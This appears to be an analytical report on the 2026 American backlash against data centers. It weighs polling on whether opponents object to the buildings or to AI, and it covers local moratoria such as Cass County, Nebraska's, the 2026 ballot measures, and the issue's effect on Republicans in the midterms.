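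The 8% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it needs to be compared with the figure for supporters. If 8% of supporters also know of a data center nearby, knowing of one has no connection with opposing one. If only 2% do, the connection is strong. Some coverage, including Fortune (2026), also reported "know of" as "live near", but people can easily live near a windowless building without knowing what it is.

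The figure also doesn't rule out NIMBY motives. Pollsters ask people to imagine a data center in their area, and someone who has never lived near a landfill can still object to having one next door. To detect NIMBYism, a pollster has to ask the same person about a project nearby and an identical one far away.

Existing polls contain only rough versions of this comparison. In Navigator's survey, 58% opposed a data center in their community but only 41% thought data centers were bad for the country, which is the pattern NIMBYism would produce. Milltown found the reverse, with 49% supporting a moratorium on new construction and only 34% opposing a data center near their home. Some people who would accept a data center nearby might still want a pause while officials work out the rules.

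The difficulty with Pew's finding is that people who live near existing data centers are not a random sample of Americans. In *Data center expansion and the AI backlash*, Grossmann (2026) interviewed Vasundhara Kaul of Purdue University, who found that counties with larger non-white populations tend to have more data centers, even after adjusting for population, available land and state tax policy. Most existing sites are also urban. People who live near data centers therefore differ from those who live farther away in more than distance, and comparing the two groups may reveal little about a rural county about to get its first data center.

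### What opponents say when pollsters ask why

In April 2026, Gallup asked web panel members who opposed data centers to explain why in their own words. Half mentioned the resources data centers use, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% who mentioned energy. Sixteen percent mentioned pollution. About a fifth mentioned local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned economic costs such as higher utility bills.

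AI came up less often. Gallup had separate categories for negative views of AI (14% of opponents) and specific concerns about AI (13%), and Masley noticed that the two might overlap. Depending on the overlap, between 14% and 27% of opponents mentioned AI.

Even 27% would overstate the audience for AI safety, because a person can dislike AI without fearing a catastrophe. In the June Fox News poll, 14% of voters described AI as a bad idea and 10% as frightening or dangerous. Someone who thinks chatbots are useless might want to block a data center but have no interest in safety tests for frontier models.

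The University of Virginia's survey also included an open-ended question. Opponents most often used the words "water", "resources" and "environment". Among both Republicans and Democrats, "water" and "power" were far ahead, although Democrats used "environment" much more than Republicans did. The other frequent words were "resources", "nature", "pollution", "noise" and "jobs". AI was not among them, which is striking because the survey had just asked about a data center "to support artificial intelligence". However, a count of single words can miss a worry that people express in many different ways.

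In July, Fox News asked opponents of data centers for their primary reason. Masley reads the answers as clear evidence that voters are worried about the buildings' immediate impact, and mostly not about AI more broadly. But respondents could give only one reason, and Masley accepts that AI might also matter to people who put something else first. The reverse link is also weak. When Fox News asked voters in June how they felt about AI, only 1% brought up stopping data centers.

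Far more opponents of data centers cite AI as a reason when a pollster suggests it. The University of Virginia asked people how much each of five factors had influenced their judgment: quality of life, the local economy, the environment, local resources and AI development. Close to 80% of opponents had considered all five, so they agreed that AI played some part, but perhaps only one in five would have brought it up themselves.

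Prompted answers are a poor guide to motives, because people tend to agree with any concern that sounds reasonable. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which lobbies for AI regulation, commissioned *Data Center National Polling* (2026), a July survey of 2,202 registered voters. The survey listed possible harms, from industrial noise to taxpayer subsidies, and between 73% and 77% of voters were concerned about each one. Those figures are too close together to rank the reasons. Navigator's figures were more spread out: 44% named energy use and higher utility costs as a top concern, 38% scarce water, and 24% secrecy and lack of local say.

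Researchers can also infer people's reasons without asking for them. In November 2025, YouGov asked 1,000 people how a large data center would affect their area and, separately, whether they would support it. Expected jobs and growth mattered as much as electricity prices in explaining support, according to Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026). YouGov asked only about local effects, so the survey could not have shown whether AI itself was a motive.

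### Masley's case that the backlash is about the buildings

Masley believes that AI could soon be extremely dangerous and would like the public to be reacting to that danger, but tentatively concludes that the backlash is mostly about data centers themselves and what people believe about them. In Masley's account, years of news stories about water and electricity convinced educated people that data centers were harmful, so when companies proposed many more of them, people predictably objected.

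The reasons that people give are the main support for this view, but Masley has two further arguments.

Americans dislike data centers far more than they dislike large technology companies, which suggests that they don't oppose the buildings as a way to hurt Big Tech. In the polling Masley cites, only 5% of Americans strongly disapprove of Google, 7% of Microsoft and 8% of Amazon. Even Facebook has a net approval of plus 13 points, while data centers are at minus 60. People who wanted to punish Amazon could also fight its warehouses, but those are among the most popular large buildings a company can propose.

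The other argument is that concern about AI seems a poor explanation for the timing of the opposition to data centers. The opposition soared within a year, but the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI has barely changed since about the time ChatGPT appeared.

Annenberg's surveys are the strongest evidence for this argument. Between the spring and summer of 2026, opposition to local data centers rose 12 points, while the share who expected AI to harm the country over the next decade went from 42% to 39%, a statistically insignificant change. Expectations of harm also varied much more with AI use than opposition to data centers did. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to harm the country and 64% opposed a local data center. Among heavy users, the figures were 29% and 60%.

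AI could still be a reason for the rise in opposition despite the timing argument, because people who already disliked AI may not have connected it with data centers until a company proposed one nearby or the news began to call them AI data centers. Their view of data centers would then change while their view of AI stayed the same. To rule this out, researchers would have to check whether opposition rose equally among people who like AI and people who do not.

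Attitudes to AI may also have changed more than Masley and Annenberg found. In Navigator's surveys, the share of Americans with an unfavorable view of AI rose 10 points, from 41% in December 2025 to 51% in September 2026. Opposition to local data centers rose more over the same months, by 26 points.

### The case that data centers stand in for AI

A competing explanation is that people fight data centers because they have no other way to fight AI. Brookings (2026) calls data centers a proxy for citizens' feedback on AI itself, since they are its most visible form. Ordinary people can't vote on whether a company trains a more powerful model, but they can speak against a data center at a zoning hearing, and they sometimes win.

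On this reading, opponents talk about water because a planning commission can reject a project over its wells or noise but has no authority over superintelligence. Opponents who want to win will raise issues that officials can act on, whatever their deeper motive. This explanation is plausible for hearings but less so for an anonymous survey, where respondents gain nothing by hiding a dislike of AI.

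The rival reading also helps explain how people rank data centers against power plants. Americans are now more willing to live near a coal plant than an AI data center, according to Heatmap polling cited in a Washington Examiner commentary. In Gallup's March survey, 53% opposed a local nuclear plant and 71% a local data center. A coal plant is worse for its neighbors' lungs than almost any data center, so physical harm alone can't account for the ranking. Masley would answer that people act on the harm they believe data centers cause, and many of these beliefs are wrong, as the record of the 267% claim shows. People may also prefer a coal plant because it supplies electricity, while a data center uses it.

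The strongest statistical evidence on this side is that people who like AI are more willing to accept data centers. In the June Fox News poll, 68% of voters who called AI innovative favored having data centers in their area, compared with 32% of all voters. Milltown found a similar pattern. These correlations are hard to interpret because optimistic people may approve of both AI and new construction, and people angry about a local project may come to dislike AI as a result.

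The polls also conflict on whether frequent AI users support local data centers. Fox News found that 54% of people who used AI at least weekly favored them, while Annenberg found that heavy users were as opposed as most other people. The two surveys defined frequent use differently and covered different populations, but neither difference obviously explains the conflict.

The closest thing to a direct test is a University of Virginia experiment described in *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (Cole 2026). Researchers randomly assigned each of 809 adults to consider a data center, a distribution warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill within 10 miles of their home. People liked warehouses most and landfills least, and they preferred the nuclear plant to the data center. They also rated data center developers as the most opportunistic of the four, meaning the most willing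 to break promises and hurt the community to get ahead.

The UVA National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), the university's overview of its research, concludes that people who judge a proposed data center are judging the whole AI industry, but the results do not establish this. People expected data centers to benefit their town the least and the country much more, and whether they would accept a facility depended largely on the local benefits they expected. These conditions produce NIMBYism, as Cole acknowledges. A third of the people who considered a warehouse spontaneously mentioned jobs, always favorably. Only 15% of those who considered a data center did so, and a fifth of that group were skeptical.

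This also weakens Masley's point about Amazon, because people may accept its warehouses for the jobs they expect and still dislike the company's power.

The experiment's main limitation is that it can't isolate the effect of AI, because a data center also differs from a warehouse in its electricity use, water use and jobs. The researchers would have needed to compare an AI data center with one that had nothing to do with AI. Masley cites a poll that made that comparison, and the AI data center was noticeably less popular. But AI data centers are usually much larger, and respondents may have known that.

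### A survey that could separate the two explanations

Masley's account and the rival one predict different reactions to the same changes in a project.

| Change | If people object to the building | If people object to AI |
|---|---|---|
| The building stores ordinary files and runs no AI | Opposition stays about the same | Opposition falls |
| The company pays its full power costs and uses little water | Opposition falls | Opposition stays about the same |
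| The company moves the project to another state | Local opponents lose interest | They still object |
| Congress requires safety tests for frontier models | Opposition stays about the same | It falls among people who fear loss of control |

There is some evidence on the second row. Chalfant (2026), in *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds*, reported that companies can weaken support for statewide moratoriums by committing to pay for electricity costs and reduce local environmental damage. That favors Masley, although people whose opposition has softened are still opposed. Masley originally cited a stronger result, in which support appeared to rise by 31 points once voters learned that a data center would recycle its water. He withdrew the claim after a reader pointed out that 31% was the share of people who had become more supportive by any amount.

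A better survey would describe the same data center to everyone, with the same acreage, power demand, water use, noise, jobs and tax payments, but randomly vary what its servers do. Some respondents would read that it trains frontier models, and others that it stores medical records and family photos. Any difference in opposition would then come from AI. The survey could also independently vary the data center's distance from the respondent's home and whether the company covers its power costs, which would measure all three motives on the same scale.

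To reliably detect a difference of 5 percentage points between versions of the text, researchers would need roughly 1,300 people for each version. The Virginia experiment had about 200 people per facility, enough to detect a difference of around 13 points.

AI safety advocates would learn most from a follow-up question that had opponents choose between two outcomes: the company builds the same data center 500 miles away with no new rules on AI, or it builds nearby and the government tests every model trained there. People who choose the distant site want the project gone, while those who accept the nearby one care enough about AI to live with the data center and are the most likely to join a coalition. To reach active opponents, the researchers should also recruit respondents from counties with a pending project and report results for the rural Republicans among them separately.

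## How do small communities stop a data center, and how many have they stopped?

Murdock, Nebraska, is a village of about 275 people in Cass County, south of Omaha, where roughly two-thirds of voters chose Trump in 2024. *Polarized America united around one issue* (Weissert and Montoya Bryan, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, conservative farmers and the state chapter of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, filled the village firehouse and together opposed labor leaders who wanted data centers. ABC News' version of the story, *In a divided America, left and right unite* (2026), incorrectly places "now-paused plans for two potential data centers" in Murdock. Both sites are elsewhere in Cass County, and neither company involved had announced a data center.

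### From rumor to moratorium in Cass County

The rumor began in the fall of 2025, when an agent for Tenaska, an Omaha energy developer, approached Rick Wheatley, who owns about 80 acres in neighboring Otoe County. The agent wanted rights to 2,000 acres near a gas pipeline for a power plant. Wheatley told Grist that the agent "kind of slipped" and said the plant was for AI, then backpedaled.

Tenaska may have wanted so much land in order to power a Google data center. Flatwater Free Press' *Google proposes Nebraska data center requiring more power than all of Lincoln* reported that documents from a public power district's private meeting in January 2026 described such a project. The documents gave no location, so Tenaska's land options were the best clue. By spring, Tenaska had optioned at least 1,123 acres in Cass County and more in three other counties, according to Flatwater Free Press'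 *A Nebraska county just banned new data centers*. The data center operator CyrusOne controlled nearly 400 acres outside Plattsmouth, the county seat.

Jayden Speed, whose family farms in Cass County, Nebraska, started Cass County Data Center Watch. The county's planning commission was already drafting zoning rules, which it discussed at public meetings in May, June and July. Residents filled a fairgrounds hall for the July 13 meeting, according to Nebraska Public Media's *Cass County moves closer to moratorium on data centers* (2026). The commission recommended rules that would allow data centers only on industrial land and require closed-loop cooling "where feasible". It also recommended a moratorium, because most members thought the rules needed more work. The one dissenter, George Tesar Jr., thought the rules were good enough and knew of at least three developers considering the county.

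The final decision came on August 11. Residents were lining up by 7 for the 8 a.m. meeting, according to Cass County Data Center Watch's press release *Cass County Commissioners Adopt 12 Month Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The minutes of the Cass County Board of Commissioners (2026) record 14 speakers for the moratorium, one against and three neutral. The commissioners adopted it for 12 months by a vote of 5 to 0. They also postponed the zoning rules to September 22, and MyTown's *Cass County, NE* shows the rules back on the agenda that day.

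Support for the pause was broad but not unanimous. Lisa Hild, whose family farm is across the road from land that Tenaska had optioned, told KMTV that the family would not sell even for a million dollars. Another resident, Mike Dale, warned that a long moratorium could leave the county behind.

The residents won a moratorium on data center permits that lasts until August 2027 unless the commissioners end it early. It does not restrict private land contracts, so Tenaska can keep signing options. The commissioners did not reject a data center, because nobody had publicly proposed one.

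Cass County had used a moratorium before, against solar power. When NextEra Energy proposed a $400 million solar farm on up to 2,000 acres of leased farmland, the county paused solar permits, wrote new zoning rules in 2023 and denied the project in February 2025, according to News Channel Nebraska's *County rejects Cass County Solar* (2025). A moratorium can therefore lead to a permanent refusal. The precedent also suggests that many people in Cass County object to any industrial project that takes up a lot of farmland, whether or not it involves AI.

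### The methods

Most campaigns start online. By August 2026, researchers had identified 580 local opposition groups on Facebook, with more than 640,000 members in total (Tilton, 2026, *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*, in the rural news outlet The Daily Yonder). That is about 1,100 members per group, though some people probably belong to several and many never attend a meeting.

A small group can be effective because it usually has to persuade only a handful of officials, whom it can also try to vote out. In Adams, a Nebraska village of 500, nearly 70 people met one Sunday in April to plan a campaign for a county moratorium. Aton (2026) points out in *Coming to a county near you* that a technology company, by contrast, may have to lobby hundreds of local governments, each with its own rules.

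Online petitions are a poorer measure of the strength of local opposition. One petition against a Tennessee project collected more than 500,000 signatures in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). People anywhere can sign such a petition, and a county commissioner has little reason to fear signers who vote elsewhere.

**Moratoria.** A moratorium is often the quickest way to stop a project, because officials don't have to decide whether they want data centers. Loup County (2026), also in Nebraska, adopted a resolution that justifies a one-year pause in the usual way, as time to finish permanent rules without setting off a rush of applications. Timing matters because in some states a developer who files a complete application is entitled to a decision under the rules in force that day.

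Many places therefore act before anyone proposes a project. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) lists several in strongly Republican areas. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium after developers approached neighboring towns. Independence County, Arkansas, banned new data centers through 2031, citing its limited water supply. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the council in Edmond, a Republican-leaning suburb of Oklahoma City, voted 5 to 0 on November 9 to extend its moratorium to June 30, 2027. Until then, Edmond will not accept rezoning or building-permit applications for data centers.

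A new Nebraska law may have unintentionally encouraged moratoria. Its supporters wanted to prevent needless delay, so it sets deadlines for counties to decide on some projects. Jon Cannon, who directs the state's association of county officials, expects some counties to respond by pausing applications until their rules are ready.

Not every conservative community wants a pause. Commissioners in Lincoln County, Nebraska, voted 3 to 2 against a moratorium in June (Peck 2026, *Lincoln County Commissioners Reject Data Center Moratorium, Regulatory Review to Continue*). The city of Kearney spent more than a decade trying to attract data centers and is about to get a campus of nearly 400 MW (Gentry 2026, *Kearney poised to go all in on data centers*).

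**Zoning rules.** Unlike a moratorium, a zoning rule doesn't expire. A county can limit data centers to industrial land, as Cass County's planners proposed. If the county has little industrial land, it would have few legal sites, but a developer who finds one has a clear path to approval. This may be why the Cass County rules had only one supporter and two opponents at the August hearing, while the moratorium had 14 supporters.

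**Referendums and initiatives.** In a referendum, opponents collect signatures to force a popular vote on a decision officials already made. In an initiative, they write a new rule themselves. Local petitions need few signatures. Opponents in Wilmington, Ohio, needed 1,122 to challenge the rezoning for a $6 billion data center, while a proposed statewide ban needed 413,487, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*.

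Opponents who seek a referendum often fail before a vote is held. In Joplin, Missouri, a Republican city, they collected about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that voters could not hold a referendum on a data center's tax incentives. Opponents of the Stratos project, a very large campus planned for heavily Republican Box Elder County, Utah, also sought a referendum. Utah allows referendums on legislative decisions, such as a change to the zoning law, but not on administrative ones, such as a permit. Opponents there can therefore have enough support and still lose if a court classifies the county's decision as administrative.

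**Lawsuits.** Opponents usually sue over a permit or a procedural mistake. In August 2026 the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, asked New Mexico's supreme court to block a new well that would supply water for building Project Jupiter, a $165 billion complex near the Mexican border. The court suspended use of the well until it decides the case. A lawsuit like this can delay a project for months, but the developer may be able to get water from another source.

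### How many projects have communities stopped?

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI company 10a Labs, publishes the most widely quoted numbers. It sells detailed reports on the political risks that developers face, so it has some commercial interest in those risks looking large. The table combines Data Center Watch's figures for 2025, those in its *Q1 2026* (2026), and the second-quarter figures that TechSpot reported. The third-quarter estimate is from another organization, Relae, and appears in McLaren (2026), *Data center cancellations double*.

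| Period | Who counted | What they counted | Projects | Announced value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | (no figure) | $156 billion |
| January–March 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| April–June 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| July–September 2026 | Relae | Canceled | 16 | $64 billion |

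These rows do not form a single series, because Relae counted only cancellations. Its lower number of projects therefore does not show that opposition weakened over the summer. Relae's count was more than double the seven cancellations it counted in the same quarter of 2025. Adding the rows would also be a mistake, because a project that stays on hold for a year could appear in several of them.

"Blocked or delayed" is a much broader category than "stopped". Data Center Watch's first report, which covered about two years up to March 2025, listed $18 billion in blocked projects and $46 billion in delayed ones. If the same proportions held in early 2026, communities blocked about $37 billion of the $130 billion, and the rest was still undecided. The proportions may have changed since then.

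A delayed project can easily survive. The developer in Lyon County, Nevada, lost six months to opposition and then won its master plan amendment. In March 2026, the council in Urbana, Ohio, in a strongly Republican county, voted 6 to 1 for a 12-month moratorium, which left the future of a $1 billion project uncertain (WYSU, 2026). That project's developer could come back in 2027, build elsewhere or give up.

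The dollar values are even less reliable than the project counts. Companies announce what they might spend over many years, often including servers they haven't ordered, and have good reason to name a large sum when they want a tax break. The total also depends heavily on a few giant projects. Project Jupiter's announced value is higher than Data Center Watch's total for all of 2025, so including one such project could double a year's figure.

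Some of these projects would have failed without any opposition. A developer may lack a customer, financing or a power connection, and can blame the neighbors when it withdraws. Relae's data are more informative because they include how each project ended. Local governments formally denied seven of the 16 and stopped four more with zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five. The 11 government decisions are the strongest evidence that local opposition can permanently stop a project at a particular site.

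Sixteen cancellations are about 1% of the more than 1,500 planned data centers on Pew's map. At that pace, communities would stop about 4% in a year. The share could be higher among projects developers are seriously pursuing, because Pew also counted land they are only holding. Even so, local opposition is not stopping most proposed data centers.

### Why most restrictions are in metropolitan areas

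Tilton examined nearly 700 local restrictions on data centers that the FracTracker Alliance, a nonprofit, had collected by August 2026. The list includes both proposed and enacted measures, and it counts ordinary zoning changes as well as bans. Local governments had enacted 84% of the restrictions, including 151 in rural areas. Only 25% of all the restrictions were in rural areas, although about two-thirds of planned data centers are. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) counts at least 100 local moratoria, a much lower figure partly because it leaves out other kinds of restriction.

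Tilton offers two main explanations. Metropolitan areas have hosted data centers for decades, so their residents and officials have had longer to react. Rural residents also find it harder to organize, because many have no local newspaper and developers keep their plans secret.

The Nebraska case supports the second explanation. Residents of Otoe and Gage counties began to discuss the project after Flatwater Free Press, a nonprofit newsroom, reported on the leaked documents and the land options. If a reporter had not connected the documents to the land options, residents might not have learned of the project until it reached a public hearing.

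The number of rural groups also fits this explanation. In June, 27% of the opposition groups that The Daily Yonder mapped (129 of 474) were in rural areas, which is close to the rural share of restrictions. Rural opponents may therefore succeed about as often as others once they organize, but organize in fewer places.

The 25% figure also depends on the definition of "rural". The Daily Yonder classifies whole counties by whether they belong to a metropolitan area. Cass County belongs to Omaha's, so the moratorium that farmers near Murdock supported counts as metropolitan. Other farming counties on the edge of a metropolitan area are also counted as metropolitan, so the share of restrictions in farm country is probably higher than 25%.

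About 14% of Americans live in nonmetropolitan counties, so these counties have more data center restrictions per resident than metropolitan ones. They have fewer per county because they make up about three-fifths of all counties.

### The 2026 ballot measures

When people vote directly on data centers, they nearly always choose tighter control. Greenwood reports that, by Ballotpedia's count, voters had decided 47 local measures in 2026 by November 4, favoring restrictions in 46.

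Other published counts look inconsistent, mostly because they cover different periods or define success differently:

- **Seventeen measures:** Data Center Watch's count of the measures that had advanced by late September, before the November ballots were final.
- **Forty-one measures in eight states:** the number scheduled for November, according to Merino (2026), in *Voters will decide on 41 data center ballot measures amid rising backlash*.
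- **At least 50 measures in 13 states:** Ballotpedia's total for the whole year, including votes before and after November 3.
- **Forty-four of 47 passed:** a count by the progressive outlet More Perfect Union, in *The Midterms’ Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, 2026). The same article also says that all but one passed, with eight still being counted.

The difference between 44 and 46 may come from measures that favored data centers. Ballotpedia counts the defeat of such a measure as a result for tighter control, even though the measure did not pass. Its April list included two such measures, one in Boulder City, Nevada, on whether to allow data centers in a particular area, and one in Augusta Township, Michigan, on whether to uphold a rezoning. If voters rejected both, 44 measures passed and 46 results favored tighter control. Late vote counting could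 also explain the gap. Ballotpedia's number is better to use because its definition is consistent.

Several of the successful measures were in Republican areas. The table gives the 2024 presidential winner in each place's county, which is only a rough guide to how the town itself votes. The Port Washington result comes from Ballotpedia, and the Ohio results come from Slade and colleagues. The Monterey Park result comes from *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026) by the California planning publication CP&DR.

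| Place | Measure | Result | County winner in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Voter approval for large tax-incentive districts | 66% in favor | Trump |
| Monterey Park, California | Ban on data centers | 86% in favor | Harris |
| Ashville, Ohio | Restriction on large data centers | Passed | Trump |
| Pataskala, Ohio | Restriction on large data centers | Passed | Trump |
| Sunbury, Ohio | Restriction on large data centers | Passed | Trump |
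| Grove City, Ohio | Restriction on large data centers | Passed | Harris |

Ohio alone held 21 votes, and many of its measures set a limit of 25 MW, which would exclude every hyperscale data center but permit a conventional one. Port Washington's measure is weaker because it applies to future tax incentives and does not stop the campus already proposed there. In *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum*, Katzenberger (2026) describes that campus as a Trump-backed project.

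The results are weaker evidence of national opinion than the winning streak suggests. More Perfect Union counted 265,967 votes, or about 5,700 per measure, and 77% of them favored restrictions. Opponents also chose most of the places that voted, since a petition reaches the ballot only where enough people sign it. The votes do show, as a poll could not, that Republican towns will adopt binding limits when organized residents ask for them.

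### How developers and states respond

A developer who loses a local vote can sue. In September 2025 the board of Saline Township, a farming community in Michigan, rejected the rezoning for a large data center. The developer, Related Digital, and the landowners sued, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate use of land. The township settled within weeks and let the project go ahead. A township with a small budget may settle even if it has a good case, because it may not be able to afford a long lawsuit.

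Developers also go to court over petitions. In Marana, Arizona, a group submitted about 2,800 signatures for a referendum on the rezoning of a 600-acre campus, then asked to withdraw them. The town clerk rejected the petitions as invalid and refused the withdrawal request. A company linked to the developer sued the town for refusing the request, while another citizens' group sued to have the petitions accepted.

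For a developer, moving to another county is often simpler than suing. Tenaska optioned land in four Nebraska counties at once, and Cass, Gage and Otoe counties have since adopted moratoria. The fourth, Lancaster County, set up a task force instead (Adcox 2026, *Lancaster County Data Center Task Force Replaces Proposed Moratorium*). Tenaska had about 680 acres there in the spring, well short of the 2,000 its agent had mentioned, but it can keep looking.

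In October the village of Hallam, in Lancaster County, unanimously approved a smaller data center, a 35 MW project on 10 acres of an existing industrial site (Sears, 2026, *Hallam Data Center Moves Forward After Unanimous Vote*). The project has a different developer, so it is not a relocation, but it shows that a village near several counties with moratoria will accept a data center that takes no farmland.

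Some opponents would be satisfied if a company moved its data center to a willing county. Ken Winston, the Nebraska Sierra Club's attorney, accepts that data centers will "happen somewhere" and wants communities to have the right to refuse them.

A statewide moratorium makes it harder to relocate a project, but states have been slower to act than counties. In July 2026, New York Governor Hochul ordered a pause of up to a year on state environmental permits for data centers of at least 50 MW. Maine's legislature voted to bar permits until November 2027, but the governor vetoed the bill because it made no exception for one project with strong local support.

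States can also take the decision away from counties. West Virginia did this in 2025 with House Bill 2014, which prevents local governments from applying their zoning, noise and lighting rules to certified "high impact" data centers. Property tax is the main local benefit of such a project, and the law gives the host county only about 30% of it.

In Tucker County, West Virginia, which votes heavily Republican, residents opposed a gas-powered data center near the towns of Davis and Thomas. Their county commissioners had no zoning decision to make, so the methods that worked in Cass County were of little use. Residents instead challenged the power plant's air permit before a state board.

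## Has the issue cost Republicans votes?

Before the midterms, voters in several conservative places unseated incumbents who had approved data centers, and Democrats then made the issue a theme of their national campaign. It is harder to tell how many votes Republicans lost over data centers in November 2026, because they were losing ground almost everywhere for other reasons.

### The first defeats

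In November 2025, Democrats beat Republican incumbents by wide margins for two seats on Georgia's Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's largest electric utility. Fortune (2025) saw that month's results as a sign that data centers had mattered in states with major new facilities, but acknowledged that no exit polls yet showed why people had voted as they did. Georgia's result has other plausible explanations. Voters may have been reacting to the utility's repeated rate increases, which were partly to pay for two nuclear reactors that ran far over budget, and city elections in Atlanta brought out Democrats on the same day.

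Festus, Missouri, in a heavily Republican county, is a clearer example. Its council approved an agreement for a $6 billion data center on 360 acres, and voters then removed all four council members on the ballot, according to Development Docket's *Data Centers Are Now a Midterm Election Issue* (2026). An opposition group also sued, alleging violations of the state's open-meetings law.

In Stokes County, North Carolina, another Republican area, primary voters ousted two county commissioners days after they approved the zoning for a large data center in a farming community, Heatmap reported. In Independence, Missouri, where a judge had ruled out a referendum on a data center's tax incentives, nearly 70% of voters chose to recall a council member who had backed the incentives. Two other supporters of the incentives had already lost races that year, according to Atmos' *Welcome to the Data Center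 Election*.

Officials who approve a data center can lose their jobs over it, even where most voters are Republicans. But these elections are poor evidence about party loyalty, because Missouri's council elections are generally nonpartisan and a primary lets Republicans punish a commissioner by choosing another Republican. These cases also don't show how often approval leads to defeat, since reporters have little reason to write about officials who approved a data center and kept their seats.

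### A divided party

Republicans had more exposure to the issue than Democrats. The research firm Cleanview found that 75% of the data centers under construction and 80% of those planned were in predominantly Republican states (CBS News, *Data center boom puts Republicans in a bind before midterm elections*, 2026). Many of the party's leaders had also recruited the companies building them. Senator Jon Husted had spent years attracting data centers to Ohio, and Governor Greg Abbott of Texas had celebrated Google's investments there.

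President Trump kept defending data center construction. In a July post quoted in McDowell News' *Data center politics*, he promised that the income would go mainly to "red States", where he said people wanted data centers as "cash cows". In a later post, quoted in Lumetta's *Data Center Backlash Becomes September Surprise*, he asserted that communities should refuse data centers only if they wanted "to end up being backwards and poor". This message was awkward for Republican candidates because many of the communities refusing data centers had voted for Trump.

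Other Republicans had taken the opposite side early. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri criticized the unchecked spread of data centers and their potential electricity costs, and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida wanted local governments to be able to refuse them. Amy Kremer, a Tea Party founder and Republican National Committee member, openly broke with Trump in September 2026. In *Sitting RNC member breaks with Trump on data centers*, Talcott (2026) expected Kremer's bus tour through midterm states to complicate close races for Republicans.

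The party's campaign officials were worried too. On August 18, the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republican senators, sent AI companies a memo warning that voters had soured on data centers. It called them "the anchor" dragging down Husted in the Ohio Senate race. The committee may have had reasons to sound alarmed when writing to wealthy companies, but its advice to candidates was consistent with the warning. Party officials urged candidates to fit their positions to local concerns about electricity, water and development, according to the Washington Examiner's *GOP gives candidates room to break on data centers* (2026).

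Many candidates departed from Trump's position on data centers. Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for Senate in Michigan, endorsed a one-year moratorium on construction, and in some governors' races both parties were running television ads about data centers, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Atmos cites a Washington Post analysis of 4,300 posts and newsletters, which found that Republican politicians' messages about data centers had turned sharply negative. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, also looked for a position different from Trump's, according to Talking Points Memo's *Thune Tries to Carve Out Lane for GOP on Data Centers* (2026).

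State and local officials have been in the hardest position. *Data centers are expensive, unpopular* (Mathur and Sharma, 2026) reports that Susan Bourgeois received her first data center pitch within 15 minutes of becoming head of Louisiana's economic development agency. Companies and a president of their own party tell officials like these that a data center is the best offer their community will ever get. A county commissioner who accepts may then face several hundred angry neighbors in a low-turnout primary, which a few hundred votes can decide.

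### The midterm results

Democrats won the November 2026 midterms, and by November 6 they had 54 Senate seats and 259 House seats. *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (Aronoff, 2026) calls this the party's biggest congressional landslide in half a century. Democrats also took at least five governorships from Republicans, in Texas, Georgia, Iowa, Nevada and Ohio, according to *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results* (Garofalo, 2026).

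Data centers were an issue in many of these victories. *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) reported that the new Democratic governors of Georgia, Ohio and Texas had all promised moratoria on construction. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Abbott after campaigning for a complete pause, which could affect up to 88.4 gigawatts of planned projects. Ohio voters removed Husted, and in South Carolina Annie Andrews unseated Republican Senator Graham, whom her advertisements called "Data Center Darline".

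Campaigns acted as though the issue could move votes. By early September, they and outside groups had spent more than $45 million on advertisements that mentioned data centers, according to MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026). The Tech Oversight Project, run by former Democratic staff members, counted 136 federal and governors' races with paid advertising about holding technology companies accountable. Much of this advertising tied Republicans to data centers through tax cuts, donations or stock holdings. Such advertisements are also accusations of corruption, so voters they persuaded may not have cared much about the data centers.

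Winning candidates' platforms are weak evidence about why they won. A Democrat who promised a moratorium in Texas was also running against an unpopular president's party in a year of high prices. Garofalo, whose organization campaigns against corporate power, thinks the data center revolt was important but lists other reasons to have expected a Democratic victory anyway: food, housing and health care costs, the war in Iran and its effect on gasoline prices, and the usual midterm losses of the president's party. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) reports that most voters in the AP Voter Poll, a 50-state survey of midterm voters, seemed exhausted by Trump. The swing was also broad, as reported in Crust News' *94.8% of U.S. Counties Shifted Away from Trump* (2026), and most of the counties that shifted had no large data center.

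Newsweek rates every member of Congress on a scale from AI skeptic to AI booster. Its *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) argued that supporting the industry hurt Republicans in the election, because 13 of the 15 House Republicans it counted as defeated, or 87%, were boosters. That figure has to be compared with the share of all House Republicans who were boosters. If three-quarters were, a random group of 15 would contain 13 or more boosters about 24% of the time. The defeated members also mostly represented competitive districts, where Republicans lose first in any bad year.

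### What voters told pollsters

Exit polls are more direct evidence, because voters report what they considered. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most important issue. Garofalo cites NBC exit polling in which 23% of voters called AI and data center development crucial to their vote and 56% called it a major factor.

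Prompted survey answers like these tend to overstate an issue's influence, and a voter can call an issue a major factor after already choosing a party. The issue lost Republicans a vote only if someone who would otherwise have voted Republican voted Democratic or stayed home because of it.

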